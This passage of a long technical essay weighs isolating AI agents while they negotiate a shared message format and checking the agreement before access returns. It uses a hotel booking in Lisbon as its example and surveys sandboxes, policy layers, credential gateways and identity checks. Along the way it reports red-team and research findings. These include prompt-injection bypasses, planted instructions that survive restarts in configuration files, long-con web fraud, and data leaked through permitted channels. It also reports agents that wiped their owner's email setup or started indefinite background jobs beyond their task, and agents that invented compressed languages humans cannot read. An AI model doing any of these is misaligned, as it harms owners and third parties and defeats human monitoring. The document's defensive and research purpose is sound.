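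In the same exercise, an agent used a shell to make up for a missing tool. A researcher who had shared a secret by email pressed the agent to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, but it had unrestricted use of a shell, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup. Its owner lost the use of the mail program, and the message was still on the provider's server. If the owner had removed the shell, the agent would have had to report that it could not delete the message.

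Shapira and colleagues also happened to record something close to a coordination phase with no controls. A researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, starting from a question about how agents coordinate. They talked for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. One of them also set up a background job to check indefinitely for messages from the other. Designing a protocol doesn't require a permanent job on the owner's server, and without write permission the agents could have produced only a document.

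These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, most of the attackers were people, and the agents had no restrictions on tool use. The setup also went against the security guidance for OpenClaw, the open-source framework the agents ran on, which advises against giving untrusted parties direct access to an agent's channels. Few businesses should connect a booking agent this way, though some probably do.

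### Harm that isolation does not prevent

An isolated agent still spends its owner's money on computing. The self-spreading message in Microsoft's test used more than 100 model calls, billed to the owners of the agents it reached. A counterpart that wanted to waste the hotel's money could prolong a discussion of date formats for hours, even if the hotel's agent had no tools.

Messages sent during the coordination phase can also affect agents after it ends. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a message leads an agent to change its own configuration file. The framework loads this file at the start of every session and the agent treats its contents as legitimate, so the attack outlasts the conversation and can spread to other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that the attack succeeded from start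 to finish in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. In all 90 trials that tested persistence, hostile text in the configuration file survived five restarts.

Filters that blocked the harmful action did not always remove the planted text. They could leave an "asymptomatic carrier", the analysis's term for an agent that behaves normally until someone gives it more permissions. This is a serious problem if the precaution is to withhold permissions and grant them later. A hotel agent might pass the check because it has no access to anything valuable while it negotiates, then act on a planted instruction as soon as it regains access to its database.

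The owner can reduce this risk by preventing the agent from writing to its own memory or configuration during coordination. A safer option is to discard the agent after it negotiates and start a new one that receives the approved protocol document but not the conversation. Hostile text could survive in the document, but the checker would have much less to examine. Isolation offers much weaker protection if the same agent keeps running with the same memory.

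### Counterparts that behave well at first

The last step of the argument assumes that the danger is greatest at first contact. But if owners restrict access at the start and relax it later, an attacker has good reason to negotiate honestly, pass the check, and attack once there is something to steal.

Gomaa and colleagues found that attacks in the conversations they studied typically came at the second or third turn, after the two agents had begun to cooperate. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 chains of interaction and found that risk rose with the level of trust between agents.

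The most direct test used a fraudulent website instead of another agent. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 simulated workplaces in which coding agents looked up help online while doing tasks such as travel reimbursement. The site gave several rounds of correct, useful help, then asked for something the user had not authorised. The fraud succeeded in 71.4% of the workplaces on average, and in 85.7% for an agent running on GPT-5.5, which suggests that the problem did not end with the models of 2025. The attacker had up to two attempts in each workplace and needed only one success, so these rates slightly overstate how often a single attempt succeeds.

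Earlier help made the later attack more likely to succeed, so an agent may be easier to mislead after a pleasant and productive negotiation than when it has just met its counterpart. Successful coordination could therefore make the execution phase more dangerous if the agent carries the conversation over and treats the counterpart as a proven partner.

This undermines the idea that an owner should grant access because the counterpart has earned trust, but the case for isolation during coordination still holds, because least privilege depends on what the task needs, whatever the counterpart intends. Under the same rule, the hotel agent should receive the inventory in the execution phase, because it needs the inventory to quote a room, but it should not receive the guest list, however well the negotiation went.

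Passing the check should likewise count as evidence only about the agreement, because a hostile agent can sign a good protocol. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the defence that worked prevented web content from authorising sensitive actions, whatever the site had done before. Attack success fell to zero, and the agents still completed every task. The same team designed both the attack and the defence, so attackers who adapt to the defence may do better. Still, the result suggests that controls on individual actions have to continue after coordination ends.

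### Formats people cannot read

Agents might also agree on a format that works well for them but that no person can follow. This can happen even when no one is hostile, because agents under pressure to save money or time may drop words that people need to understand a message.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that current models can do this. Two agents had to treat an invented alien patient. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other knew which treatment suited which symptom, so they had to communicate. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time. The researchers tested three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters, and with or without a separate channel for discussion between rounds, where messages did not count towards the limit.

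The agents kept using English with the loose limit, but with the tight limit and the discussion channel, they developed compressed languages that the researchers describe as incomprehensible to humans. Average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on English predicts a text, rose from 320 with the loose limit and no discussion channel to 1,700 with the tight limit and the channel. The languages had consistent rules, and the agents could use them to form and understand new expressions.

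These languages needed the discussion channel to develop, and that channel closely resembles a coordination phase, since in both, agents stop working on the task to agree on conventions for later messages. Giving agents a protected period to negotiate could therefore make an unreadable format more likely, particularly if they expect a penalty for every character afterwards. Withholding tools and data does not prevent this, because agents need neither to invent a shorthand.

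The weaker models in the study, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, did not develop their own languages, but they could learn an existing one by observing how other agents used it. A format that two advanced agents devise could therefore spread to simpler agents that would not have invented it, and to owners who had no part in the negotiation.

Models can also produce such formats on request. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models told to communicate efficiently or covertly developed protocols that outside observers found hard to interpret. The models often understood these protocols better than people did. A second language model might be able to translate for a human checker, but the checker would have to trust its translation.

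A format that people cannot read makes a system harder to maintain and to secure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that people cannot easily debug or monitor messages they do not understand, or detect malicious behaviour in them. The problem is more immediate for the proposed precaution, because someone must check the agreement before the agents regain access, and a reviewer who does not understand the format can check very little.

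Short messages become a problem when they use conventions that the protocol document doesn't explain. The Lisbon agents could send "D3" for a double room for three nights, and anyone with the document could look it up. In the alien-patient experiment, the agents agreed on their conventions in the discussion channel, so a record of that channel might have served as a rough dictionary. An owner who isolates agents during coordination can keep the same kind of record, and can refuse any format whose document does not explain every code in ordinary language.

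## How tools, data and write access are withheld

An owner can cut an agent off from a tool in the prompt, in the list of tools, in the software that handles each call, in the operating system, on the network, or wherever the owner keeps the passwords. These controls range greatly in strength, from a prompt, which only influences what the model tries to do, to a blocked connection, which works whatever the model tries. Most of the evidence comes from coding assistants and company chat agents, and no one seems to have published a system built to isolate two agents while they negotiate a format. The same controls should work for the Lisbon agents, because they are also programs that read files, open connections and hold credentials.

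### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest control to add is an instruction telling the hotel agent to leave the guest records alone until someone has checked the agreement. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. The team encountered this kind of instruction more often than any other protection, and reliably got past it. Often the testers only had to say that they were administrators or were debugging the system. Some owners had added another model to judge inputs or outputs, but the testers could persuade it in the same way.

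Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt on one benchmark, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher figure is the better guide to a negotiation, because a counterpart that can keep sending messages gets many attempts.

Some attacks give a model no reason for suspicion because the instructions come from its own user and look like routine work. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network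 access would have stopped the attack.

Telling an agent in the prompt that its tools are off is still useful, because the agent should then waste fewer messages trying to use them. Brooker (2026), an engineer at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that careful prompting helps agents succeed and keeps costs down, but that safety needs a control outside the agent.

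### Tool lists that change with the phase

The harness can also offer the model a shorter list of tools during coordination. Terrarium, the test environment in which ten agents scheduled meetings, does this. According to UMass' *Terrarium Framework Documentation*, `toolset_discovery.py` selects the permitted tools based on the environment and the phase. In the planning phase, an agent gets `get_blackboard_events`, which reads the shared message boards, and `post_message`, which writes to them. `schedule_meeting`, which books a meeting, comes from a separate list that each environment supplies.

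In Terrarium, a planning agent can still have environment and outside tools, because an environment can make its own functions available in either phase and agents combine these lists with tools from MCP servers. To isolate agents while they plan, an owner who copied the design for the Lisbon booking would need a coordination list that contained only the message functions.

Terrarium also runs the message boards and the environment's functions on one server, at one address. The tool list limits only what the agent's code offers the model, so a program that reached the server another way might be able to call `schedule_meeting` early, unless the server also checked the phase.

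A short list of tools is still unsafe if one of them is too broad. NVIDIA's red team found that a tool for writing files can be nearly as dangerous as an unrestricted shell. Text placed in a startup file or in an agent's configuration runs as code when another program loads it. The hotel agent doesn't need a writing tool to save the draft protocol document, because the harness can save it from the agent's last message.

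### A policy layer that refuses calls

A policy layer is software between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call by fixed rules. Unlike a tool list, which only includes or excludes whole tools, a policy can depend on the details of a call. Brooker's sample rule lets a caller identified as the refund agent issue a refund if the amount is below 500. The rule is applied only to the call, so nothing a counterpart writes in the conversation can change whether a given call is allowed. The Lisbon hotel could use a similar rule to permit one reservation of up to three nights if the owner's records mark the agreement as approved.

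Rules can also cover the route that information takes. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply mandatory access control, an approach in which the system's owner sets rules that its users and programs cannot relax. Their system, SEAgent, works in three steps:

1. The owner labels every agent, tool and database with its security properties.
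2. SEAgent records which of them have passed information to which others, including messages between agents.
3. When an agent tries to act, SEAgent compares the path so far with the rules, and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Tracking messages between agents matters because an agent with few permissions can ask one with more to act for it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. A hostile hotel agent would be attempting one if it asked the travel agent to look something up.

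In tests by Ji and colleagues, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from each other and uses a language model to plan, lowered task success by up to 34%. Restricting particular flows of information may therefore interfere less with agents' tasks than isolating every tool. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. SEAgent's labels are also fixed in advance, so an owner would have to add a way to change access when the negotiation ends.

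Policies are weakest when they try to recognise safe commands by their text. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers staged in 2025 on two proprietary agent products. One product allowed only approved terminal commands, a list that left out those its developers considered dangerous. Two of the approved commands had little-known features that start other programs, so the testers could run anything they liked. A rule for a narrow tool, such as one that creates a single reservation, is much easier to get right.

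NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a policy layer can inspect a command before it starts, but does not observe or control the actions of any program that the command launches.

### Limits in the operating system

The operating system can restrict every program the agent starts. OpenAI uses this method for its coding agent Codex. Each command runs with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them. If the hotel agent wrote a script to open the guest records, the operating system would block the read even though the script never called a tool.

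How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, Codex can write only in its working folder and has no network access, but it can read most of the computer because programming tools depend on files stored in many places. Configuration files that contain access keys may therefore stay readable. This is a reasonable compromise for programming, but an agent negotiating a message format needs no programming tools, so its owner can block reading as well.

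Codex offers named sets of permissions, which OpenAI's *Permissions* calls profiles. An owner could define one profile for coordination and another for execution, and have the harness switch between them. The built-in `:read-only` profile would not suit coordination because it prevents changes but still lets the agent read. Read-only planning modes in other products have the same limitation.

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory:

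- Block network access except to known destinations.
- Block writing outside the working folder.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule on configuration files addresses planted instructions that survive a restart, but files written inside the permitted folder can still do harm later. In OpenAI's example, an agent changes a code-formatting program stored in the project, and the user's editor then runs it outside the sandbox. A routine that an agent writes during coordination poses the same danger, because its owner will later run it with access to the database.

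Anthropic uses three levels of isolation. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service gets a temporary container, a sealed-off workspace on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The temporary container seems best for coordination, because nothing the counterpart planted should outlast the session unless the owner copies it out. The owner should still test that the files disappear, because data persisted from one container to the next in one of the products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked.

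Isolation also has to begin before the harness handles any outside content. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let hostile code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a downloaded project's settings file at startup and ran a command from it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A travel agent's harness would make the same mistake if it downloaded and processed the hotel's Agent Card before starting the sandbox.

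A sealed environment can also block the owner's monitoring. Companies that evaluated Anthropic's Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy was to provide event logs, but administrators collect these afterwards, so they do not allow live monitoring. A negotiation is easier to monitor because the harness relays every message between the agents and can keep a complete transcript outside the sandbox.

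### A network with one permitted channel

An isolated agent must still reach its counterpart. In Brooker's design, the sandbox lets the agent send data only to a gateway. NVIDIA's red team found that strict limits on outgoing connections made attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers could no longer connect directly to the agent's environment and had to work through the agent itself.

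The agent also needs to reach its model, which often runs on another company's servers. The owner can permit that connection, or keep the agent's loop outside the sandbox and confine only the files and commands. Strands Agents, a toolkit from AWS for building agents, keeps the loop outside. An owner who does this has to make sure the loop has no other tools to call during coordination.

Even the connection an agent needs to reach its model can be used to steal data. Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that screened outgoing traffic checked only the destination,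 so it let the files through. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

A rule that permits an address permits everything that anyone can do there. If the Lisbon hotel rents its A2A service from a large cloud platform, a rule that allows the platform's whole domain may also allow uploads to other customers' storage. The gateway should permit only one operation, sending a message to one A2A task, and should attach the travel company's identity itself. NVIDIA also recommends limiting address look-ups, because an attacker can hide data in the names an agent looks up.

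When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it blocks some network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. While agents negotiate how to communicate, their owner can block all unfamiliar destinations, since the agents have no reason to contact anyone else.

In Anthropic's incidents, long-established components such as virtual machines and system-call filters worked as intended, but the company's own custom-built proxy failed. This is a concern for the proposed precaution, because a gateway that distinguishes coordination from execution would be new, custom software, at least until a supplier offers a well-tested one.

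### Credentials kept outside the agent

A sandbox may contain credentials for systems outside it. NVIDIA's red team found access keys in environment variables (settings that programs read from memory), in command histories and in files that command-line tools had left on disk. An agent with a shell can print any of these.

The alternative is to store credentials elsewhere and attach them only to approved requests. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the main computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a limited session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. The travel company could go further by issuing no token during coordination, creating one for the execution phase, and revoking it after the booking.

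Giving each agent a separate identity makes it easier to withhold access. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that a new AWS service, IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials. An owner could give the negotiating agent an identity with no access to the reservation system and run the booking under a different one.

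Hiding a credential prevents theft but not misuse. If the gateway adds the database password to every request it receives, a hijacked hotel agent can cancel reservations without seeing the password. The gateway therefore has to refuse the agent's database requests during coordination.

### A rule table for the Lisbon booking

Together, these controls could give the two Lisbon agents the following rules. Each company would enforce its own half of the table, and its policy layer would block anything not listed.

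| Agent | Resource | Coordination phase | Execution phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Messages to the counterpart | Allowed, with limits on length and number | Allowed, in the agreed format |
| Both | Description of the owner's own system | In the prompt | In the prompt |
| Both | Web access and shell | None | None |
| Both | The agent's memory and configuration | No access | Read only |
| Travel | Calendar | No access | Read, for the travel dates only |
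| Travel | Price limit of €180 a night | No access | Read, but never send to the hotel |
| Travel | Passport number | No access | The gateway adds it to the final booking if the hotel requires it |
| Travel | Payment card | No access | The gateway makes one payment of up to €540 |
| Hotel | Room inventory | No access | Read, for the requested dates |
| Hotel | Price list, including the €150 minimum | No access | Read, but never send the minimum |
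| Hotel | Reservations | No access | Create one, with no right to change or cancel others |
| Hotel | Other guests' records | No access | No access |

Neither agent can use a shell or read other guests' records in either phase, because booking a room doesn't require it. The payment limit of three nights at €180 would hold even if the hotel agent talked the travel agent into a higher price.

The rules against sending a price are the hardest to enforce. Once the travel agent has read the €180 limit, it may reveal the figure in words that simple rules would miss. A safer design keeps the limit in a small program that reports only whether an offer is acceptable, although a hotel agent could still work out the limit by making enough offers.

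Neither agent should be able to change its own phase. The record of the current phase has to stay outside the sandbox, because otherwise an agent could move itself into the execution phase by writing "execution" in a file it controls.

### Strands Box as a full example

AWS released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, in October 2026. It combines most of these controls in one product, which so far runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, as a preview for developers. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes how the parts fit together. The kernel, the core of the operating system, confines the agent. Its actions can then leave the sandbox only through four checkpoints:

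- a shell interpreter, which handles commands
- a Python interpreter, which handles Python code
- a broker for MCP servers, which handles tool calls
- a gateway, which handles network traffic

Each checkpoint submits the action to a shared policy engine, which blocks anything that no rule permits. The rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026. A Dogwood rule can depend on what the agent has already done, because all four checkpoints write to the same event history.

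Suppose a prompt injection leads an agent to read a customer file with a Python script and then send the contents out with a shell command. The Python interpreter records the read. When the agent later tries to make a web request, the engine finds the read in the history and refuses the request. Checking each tool separately would miss the connection, because each action might be harmless on its own. Other rules can cap payments at $100 a day, or posts to the chat service Slack at three in ten minutes. A fourth post fails with an error message that includes the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to get around the limit.

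AWS says that rules can refer to the outcomes of past actions as well as the actions themselves. The Lisbon hotel might use this to control the change of phase. Its agent would submit the finished agreement to a checking service, and a rule would permit inventory queries only if the history contained that service's approval. The agent could request approval repeatedly but could not grant it. This use is an extrapolation, since none of AWS's examples involves negotiation between two companies' agents. In August, InfoQ (2026) listed policies for multi-agent systems, including handoffs between agents, among the features still on Dogwood's roadmap.

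Strands Box also keeps keys away from the agent. For services the owner has configured, the agent holds a placeholder, and the network gateway substitutes the real key as the request leaves. If the agent prints its environment variables, it reveals only placeholders for those keys.

An owner can grant files to the agent directly. The operating system then limits access to those files, but the event history doesn't record when the agent reads them. If the hotel granted its guest records this way, a rule that blocked web requests after the agent read them would never take effect. Files that need such rules have to stay off the list of directly granted files.

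Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, admits that Strands Box adds a lot of code that users have to trust, including complicated parts such as the interpreters. A bug in any of these parts could let an agent bypass the policy, and Anthropic's experience with its own proxy is a reason to take that risk seriously. An agent that may only send messages during a coordination phase needs no shell or Python interpreter, and leaving them out removes most of the code that could fail. Strands Box is more useful in the execution phase, when an agent needs real tools and the owner cares about how it combines them.

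### Sandboxes that fail silently

An owner can configure a sandbox correctly and still have an unprotected agent. The Duo Agent Platform from GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and test code, runs agents in a sandbox that limits which files and network destinations they can reach. The sandbox works only if the agent's software image includes the sandbox program, the session runs on GitLab's job-running software, and the job has permission to create the isolated environment. If any of these conditions fails, the agent runs without the sandbox, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log.

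Such a run looks like a success. The agent finishes its task, possibly faster than usual, so no one has a reason to read the log. If the Lisbon agents coordinated in these circumstances, both owners would believe the agents had negotiated without access to data, and might check the transcript less carefully.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox cannot start, which engineers call failing closed. A coordination phase should always fail closed, since a delayed booking does far less harm than a leaked guest list. However, the setting depends on finding the sandbox program in the job, and a project that supplies its own software image also supplies that program, which may not be genuine.

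GitLab runs a project's setup script before the sandbox starts, so the script can read the access tokens of the user who launched the job. Anyone who can edit the script can affect what runs in other people's environments, and GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes.

GitLab suggests testing the sandbox with a job that prints evidence of what it can reach. Before each negotiation, a harness could run a similar test by trying to open a dummy guest file and contact a forbidden address, and start the conversation only if both fail. The test takes little time and would catch most accidental failures, but not a sandbox that someone has deliberately altered to pass.

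### Whether hosted agents need a sandbox

Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, argues that the term "sandbox" means little for many business agents. It distinguishes agents on someone's own computer, which may do almost anything, from shared agents that a company hosts for a specific job. A hosted agent's model only turns text into text, and its tools are ordinary web services that companies already know how to secure with logins, permissions, firewalls and usage limits. Octopus Deploy therefore recommends restricting the tools rather than adding a special layer around the agent.

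The Lisbon hotel's agent is probably of this kind, and the argument is largely right for it. If the agent can act only through an inventory service and a reservation service, the hotel can isolate it without a virtual machine by having both services refuse its requests until the agreement passes the check. But a service's usual permissions only establish who may call it, so someone still has to add a rule that blocks the agent until the counterpart's proposal has been checked.

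The argument also depends on the agent running no code of its own. Octopus Deploy accepts that scripts written by a model need a sandbox, and agents that negotiate a format as in Agora may write routines to handle it. Existing cloud security may not be enough for such code. The developers whose products Eykholt and colleagues tested had assumed it was, because the same infrastructure had safely hosted other applications. Once the testers could run commands in the products' containers, they found internal storage with copies of customers' code in one and unrestricted outgoing connections in the other. Unlike an ordinary application, which does what its programmers wrote, an agent that writes and runs code may do something an attacker has just suggested.

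Octopus Deploy sets aside the risk that a model's text might do harm, reasoning that people do not usually read a hosted agent's output. But when two companies' agents negotiate, the output goes straight to an outsider.

### Messages as a way out

The channel to the counterpart has to stay open, and it can carry anything in the agent's context, meaning all the text the model receives. NVIDIA's red team tested agents whose owners had blocked direct connections to outside servers. The testers could not send stolen keys to their own machine, so they led the agents through small, harmless-looking requests until several of the secrets appeared in the chat.

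A filter on outgoing messages can catch a passport number in its usual form, but it will probably miss the same number spelled out in words or split across three sample bookings. Data can also leak without an attacker. If the hotel agent asked for a worked example, like the one in Agora's weather protocol, the travel agent might write a booking with its traveller's real name and dates, which would then appear in the finished protocol document.

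The reliable remedy is to keep private information out of the agent's context. The owner can start a fresh agent for the negotiation, with stored memories and chat history switched off, and give it only a description of the owner's system and some invented data for examples. Error messages can also leak information. A refusal that names the rule, as in Strands Box, helps the agent, but if the agent repeats it to the counterpart, it reveals something about its owner's systems.

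The channel also lets in outside text. Anthropic warns that a system may trust the output of its own helper agents more than it trusts raw tool results, which gives an attacker a way to make hostile text look reliable. The isolated agent is such a helper, and it returns a protocol document that the counterpart partly wrote. The agent that later makes the booking should therefore treat the document as untrusted text.

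The fields an agent requests can themselves reveal information about its user. If a travel agent requests a field for wheelchair access, the hotel can infer, before receiving any booking data, that the traveller might use a wheelchair. An agent that has no information about the traveller cannot reveal this, but it may also fail to request the field.

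## How an agreement is checked before access is granted

When the Lisbon agents finish negotiating, up to three things can pass into the execution phase, and each can carry something harmful:

- The protocol document may contain a field that reveals private data, or a sentence that a model later reads as an instruction.
- The routine is a program, so it may do something the document doesn't mention, either by mistake or because the counterpart's wording led the model to write it that way.
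- The conversation, if it stays in the model's context, includes everything the counterpart wrote, even requests that never reached the document.

No one seems to have published a complete procedure for checking agreements before restoring access. The procedure below combines steps from several systems and runs the automated checks first, so that nobody reviews an agreement that a program could have rejected.

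1. Confirm the counterpart's identity.
2. Compare the document with a fixed schema.
3. Test the routine on invented records in a sandbox.
4. Have a person or a separate program approve the result.
5. Record the hash of the approved text and refuse any other.
6. Start the execution phase with a fresh context.

If any step fails, the agents stay isolated.

### Identity and access tokens

Without an identity check, the hotel might approve an agreement with one company's agent and then deal with an impostor. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system that lets owners control who may contact their agents. It relies on a central service, the Provider, which keeps a register of users and their agents. For the Lisbon booking, it would work like this:

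1. The hotel registers its agent, uploads a batch of one-time keys and sets a contact policy, which lists the agents that may make contact and how many keys each may use.
2. The travel agent asks the Provider for the hotel agent. If the policy allows it, the Provider releases one key and the hotel agent's signed contact details.
3. Both agents compute the same secret from their keys without sending it. The hotel agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
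4. The travel agent attaches the token to every message, and the hotel agent checks that the token is valid and belongs to this sender. When the token runs out, the travel agent has to ask the Provider for another key.

The agents otherwise talk directly, so the extra time depends mostly on how often they return to the Provider. For *m* requests, with *Q* requests allowed per token, Syros and colleagues model it as:

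extra time = (round trip to the Provider + time for cryptography) × (*m* / *Q*, rounded up)

The SAGA researchers measured about 7 milliseconds for the cryptography. If getting each token also takes a 150-millisecond round trip, 100 requests at 10 per token add about 1.6 seconds. Allowing fewer requests per token adds more time, but a hijacked agent can then send fewer messages before it has to ask for another token. The researchers estimated that, with the agents and the Provider on different continents, SAGA would add 0.165 seconds to tasks that took 28 to 365 seconds, or less than 0.6%.

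The hotel could issue one token for coordination, good for perhaps 20 messages, and another once the agreement passes the checks. SAGA allows tokens for specific tasks, but its evaluation did not cover this use. Because the tokens control who may message the hotel agent but not which tools it may use, the hotel still needs a policy layer.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested *SAGA*, which they presented at the security conference NDSS, against eight kinds of attack. It rejected agents with no certificate, with an expired or stolen token, or with another agent's credentials. But an agent with a valid token could still send hostile messages until the token expired. The paper lists defending against prompt injection as a non-goal. With an identity check, the hotel knows whom to block or hold responsible, but it still has to check what that counterpart wrote.

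Attackers also have reason to target the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could register users without verifying that they were real people, give out extra keys, or ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent. Of the defences the paper compares, the strongest runs many copies of the Provider so that uncompromised copies can outvote compromised ones, but it handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original capacity, and having agents send it test requests kept about 85%. The latter two defences detect most kinds of misbehaviour after it starts, which is probably enough for a hotel booking, where identity is only one of several checks.

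### Comparing the document with a schema

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents DelftClaw, a system that already does several of the remaining checks. An agent sends others a plain-text description of a protocol, and each recipient has a language model turn it into code. Every description follows the same eight-section schema, which covers topics such as the messages, the information to store between them, and the errors. The last section contains worked examples that pair an input with the correct output. Before generating any code, the recipient checks that the required sections are present.

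The Lisbon owners could use a stricter schema that requires every price field to state the currency, whether the price includes tax, and whether it covers one night or the whole stay. The schema could also reject any field that is not on the owner's list, such as a mandatory field for the guest's maximum budget.

A schema can't catch everything, because a permitted field called "notes" could contain anything. A program can also confirm that a tax statement is present, but not that it is true. DelftClaw's descriptions explain in ordinary sentences how to handle each message, so a hostile instruction placed in the right section could pass the check. Owners can reduce this risk by replacing sentences with fixed choices where possible, but a new kind of service will usually need some explanation in words.

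### Testing the routine

Two agents can have the same document and still write routines that behave differently. Emilov measured how often this happens, using three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and four protocols. The simplest protocol returns a message with an exclamation mark added. The most complex transfers a file in parts and checks that it arrived intact.

In the first experiment, the models built each protocol from a description that came with a reference program. All 360 builds ran, passed the worked examples, and matched the reference program's specified behaviour in further tests, which included unusual inputs. The cheapest models did as well as the most expensive.

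The second experiment is closer to a negotiation because the models wrote or extended the descriptions themselves. Between 84% and 89% of these builds ran and passed their own examples, depending on the model and its settings. Emilov then compared pairs of builds made from the same description:

| Protocol | Pairs that behaved alike, same model | Pairs that behaved alike, different models |
|---|---|---|
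| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

The Lisbon agents may well run on different models, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. A booking protocol probably resembles the payment protocol more than file transfer, but even on the payment protocol about one pair in twelve disagreed. The three models Emilov tested all come from one company. Each document also had a single author, whereas two negotiating agents would write theirs together. The results are a good reason to test every pair of routines before real money depends on them.

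Emilov tested pairs by connecting them and sending messages through both. The Lisbon owners could do the same with invented bookings. Suppose a test booking is for three nights at a rate of 170, with an invented tax of 10%. If the hotel's routine calculates a total of €561 and the travel company's calculates €510, the owners have found the misunderstanding about tax before it affects a real traveller.

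Each owner should write some of the test cases privately, because a counterpart that writes a harmful protocol can also write examples that the protocol passes. This could happen in DelftClaw, where the worked examples arrive inside the document and no outside authority has to supply them.

The tests have to run in a sandbox because the recipient builds a program from the document it receives and runs it on its own computer. If a weather service builds and runs a bad routine, it may lose its files, not just receive bad data. According to Emilov, neither Agora nor the Agent Network Protocol specifies limits on what such code may do. DelftClaw permits only a small part of the Python language, with no access to files, the network or other programs. Emilov did not try to break out of these limits, so it is unknown how well they would withstand an attacker. The limits also prevent a routine from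 querying the hotel's inventory. The owner could instead have the routine return a request for dates and let separate, trusted code run the query.

### Approval and the approved text

Someone then has to decide whether the agreement is acceptable. Codex offers a precedent for both human and automatic approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally asks the user before it takes an action outside its sandbox. The user can instead send these requests to a reviewer agent, which looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions. If the reviewer crashes, gives an unreadable answer or takes too long, Codex does not run the action.

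Codex's reviewer judges one action at a time, which is easier than judging a whole agreement. A reviewer of agreements would also read text that the counterpart partly wrote, so a prompt injection could reach it. An owner can limit the damage by giving the reviewer no tools, letting it answer only "approve" or "refuse", and never letting it overrule a failed schema check or test. The agent that negotiated the agreement should not review it, because the counterpart could have influenced that agent throughout the conversation.

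A separate program should search the transcript for private data. The travel agent was supposed to have none, so if the traveller's real name appears, the isolation has failed and the owner needs to find out why before granting access.

After approval, the harness records the document's hash and compares it with the hash cited in each later message. DelftClaw uses SHA-1, as Agora does, but Emilov warns that two different texts can now be created with the same SHA-1 hash. A counterpart that helps write the document could prepare a harmless version for approval and a harmful one to substitute later. A stronger hash such as SHA-256 prevents this, and so does keeping the approved copy instead of downloading it again.

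The routine needs its own hash, because approving the document doesn't approve whatever code a model writes from it next time. When Emilov's models built the same description repeatedly, between 3% and 70% of pairs of builds had different source code, depending on the protocol and settings. The owner should keep the routine that passed the tests and repeat the tests if anyone rebuilds it.

### A fresh start, as in OpenSSH

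OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has started a new process between phases for more than twenty years. An SSH server has to handle messages from strangers before it knows who they are. In older versions, the code that did this had full control of the computer, so one programming error could give a stranger the same control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server in two:

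1. An unprivileged process handles all messages from the client. Before login, it has no special rights and can see only an empty folder.
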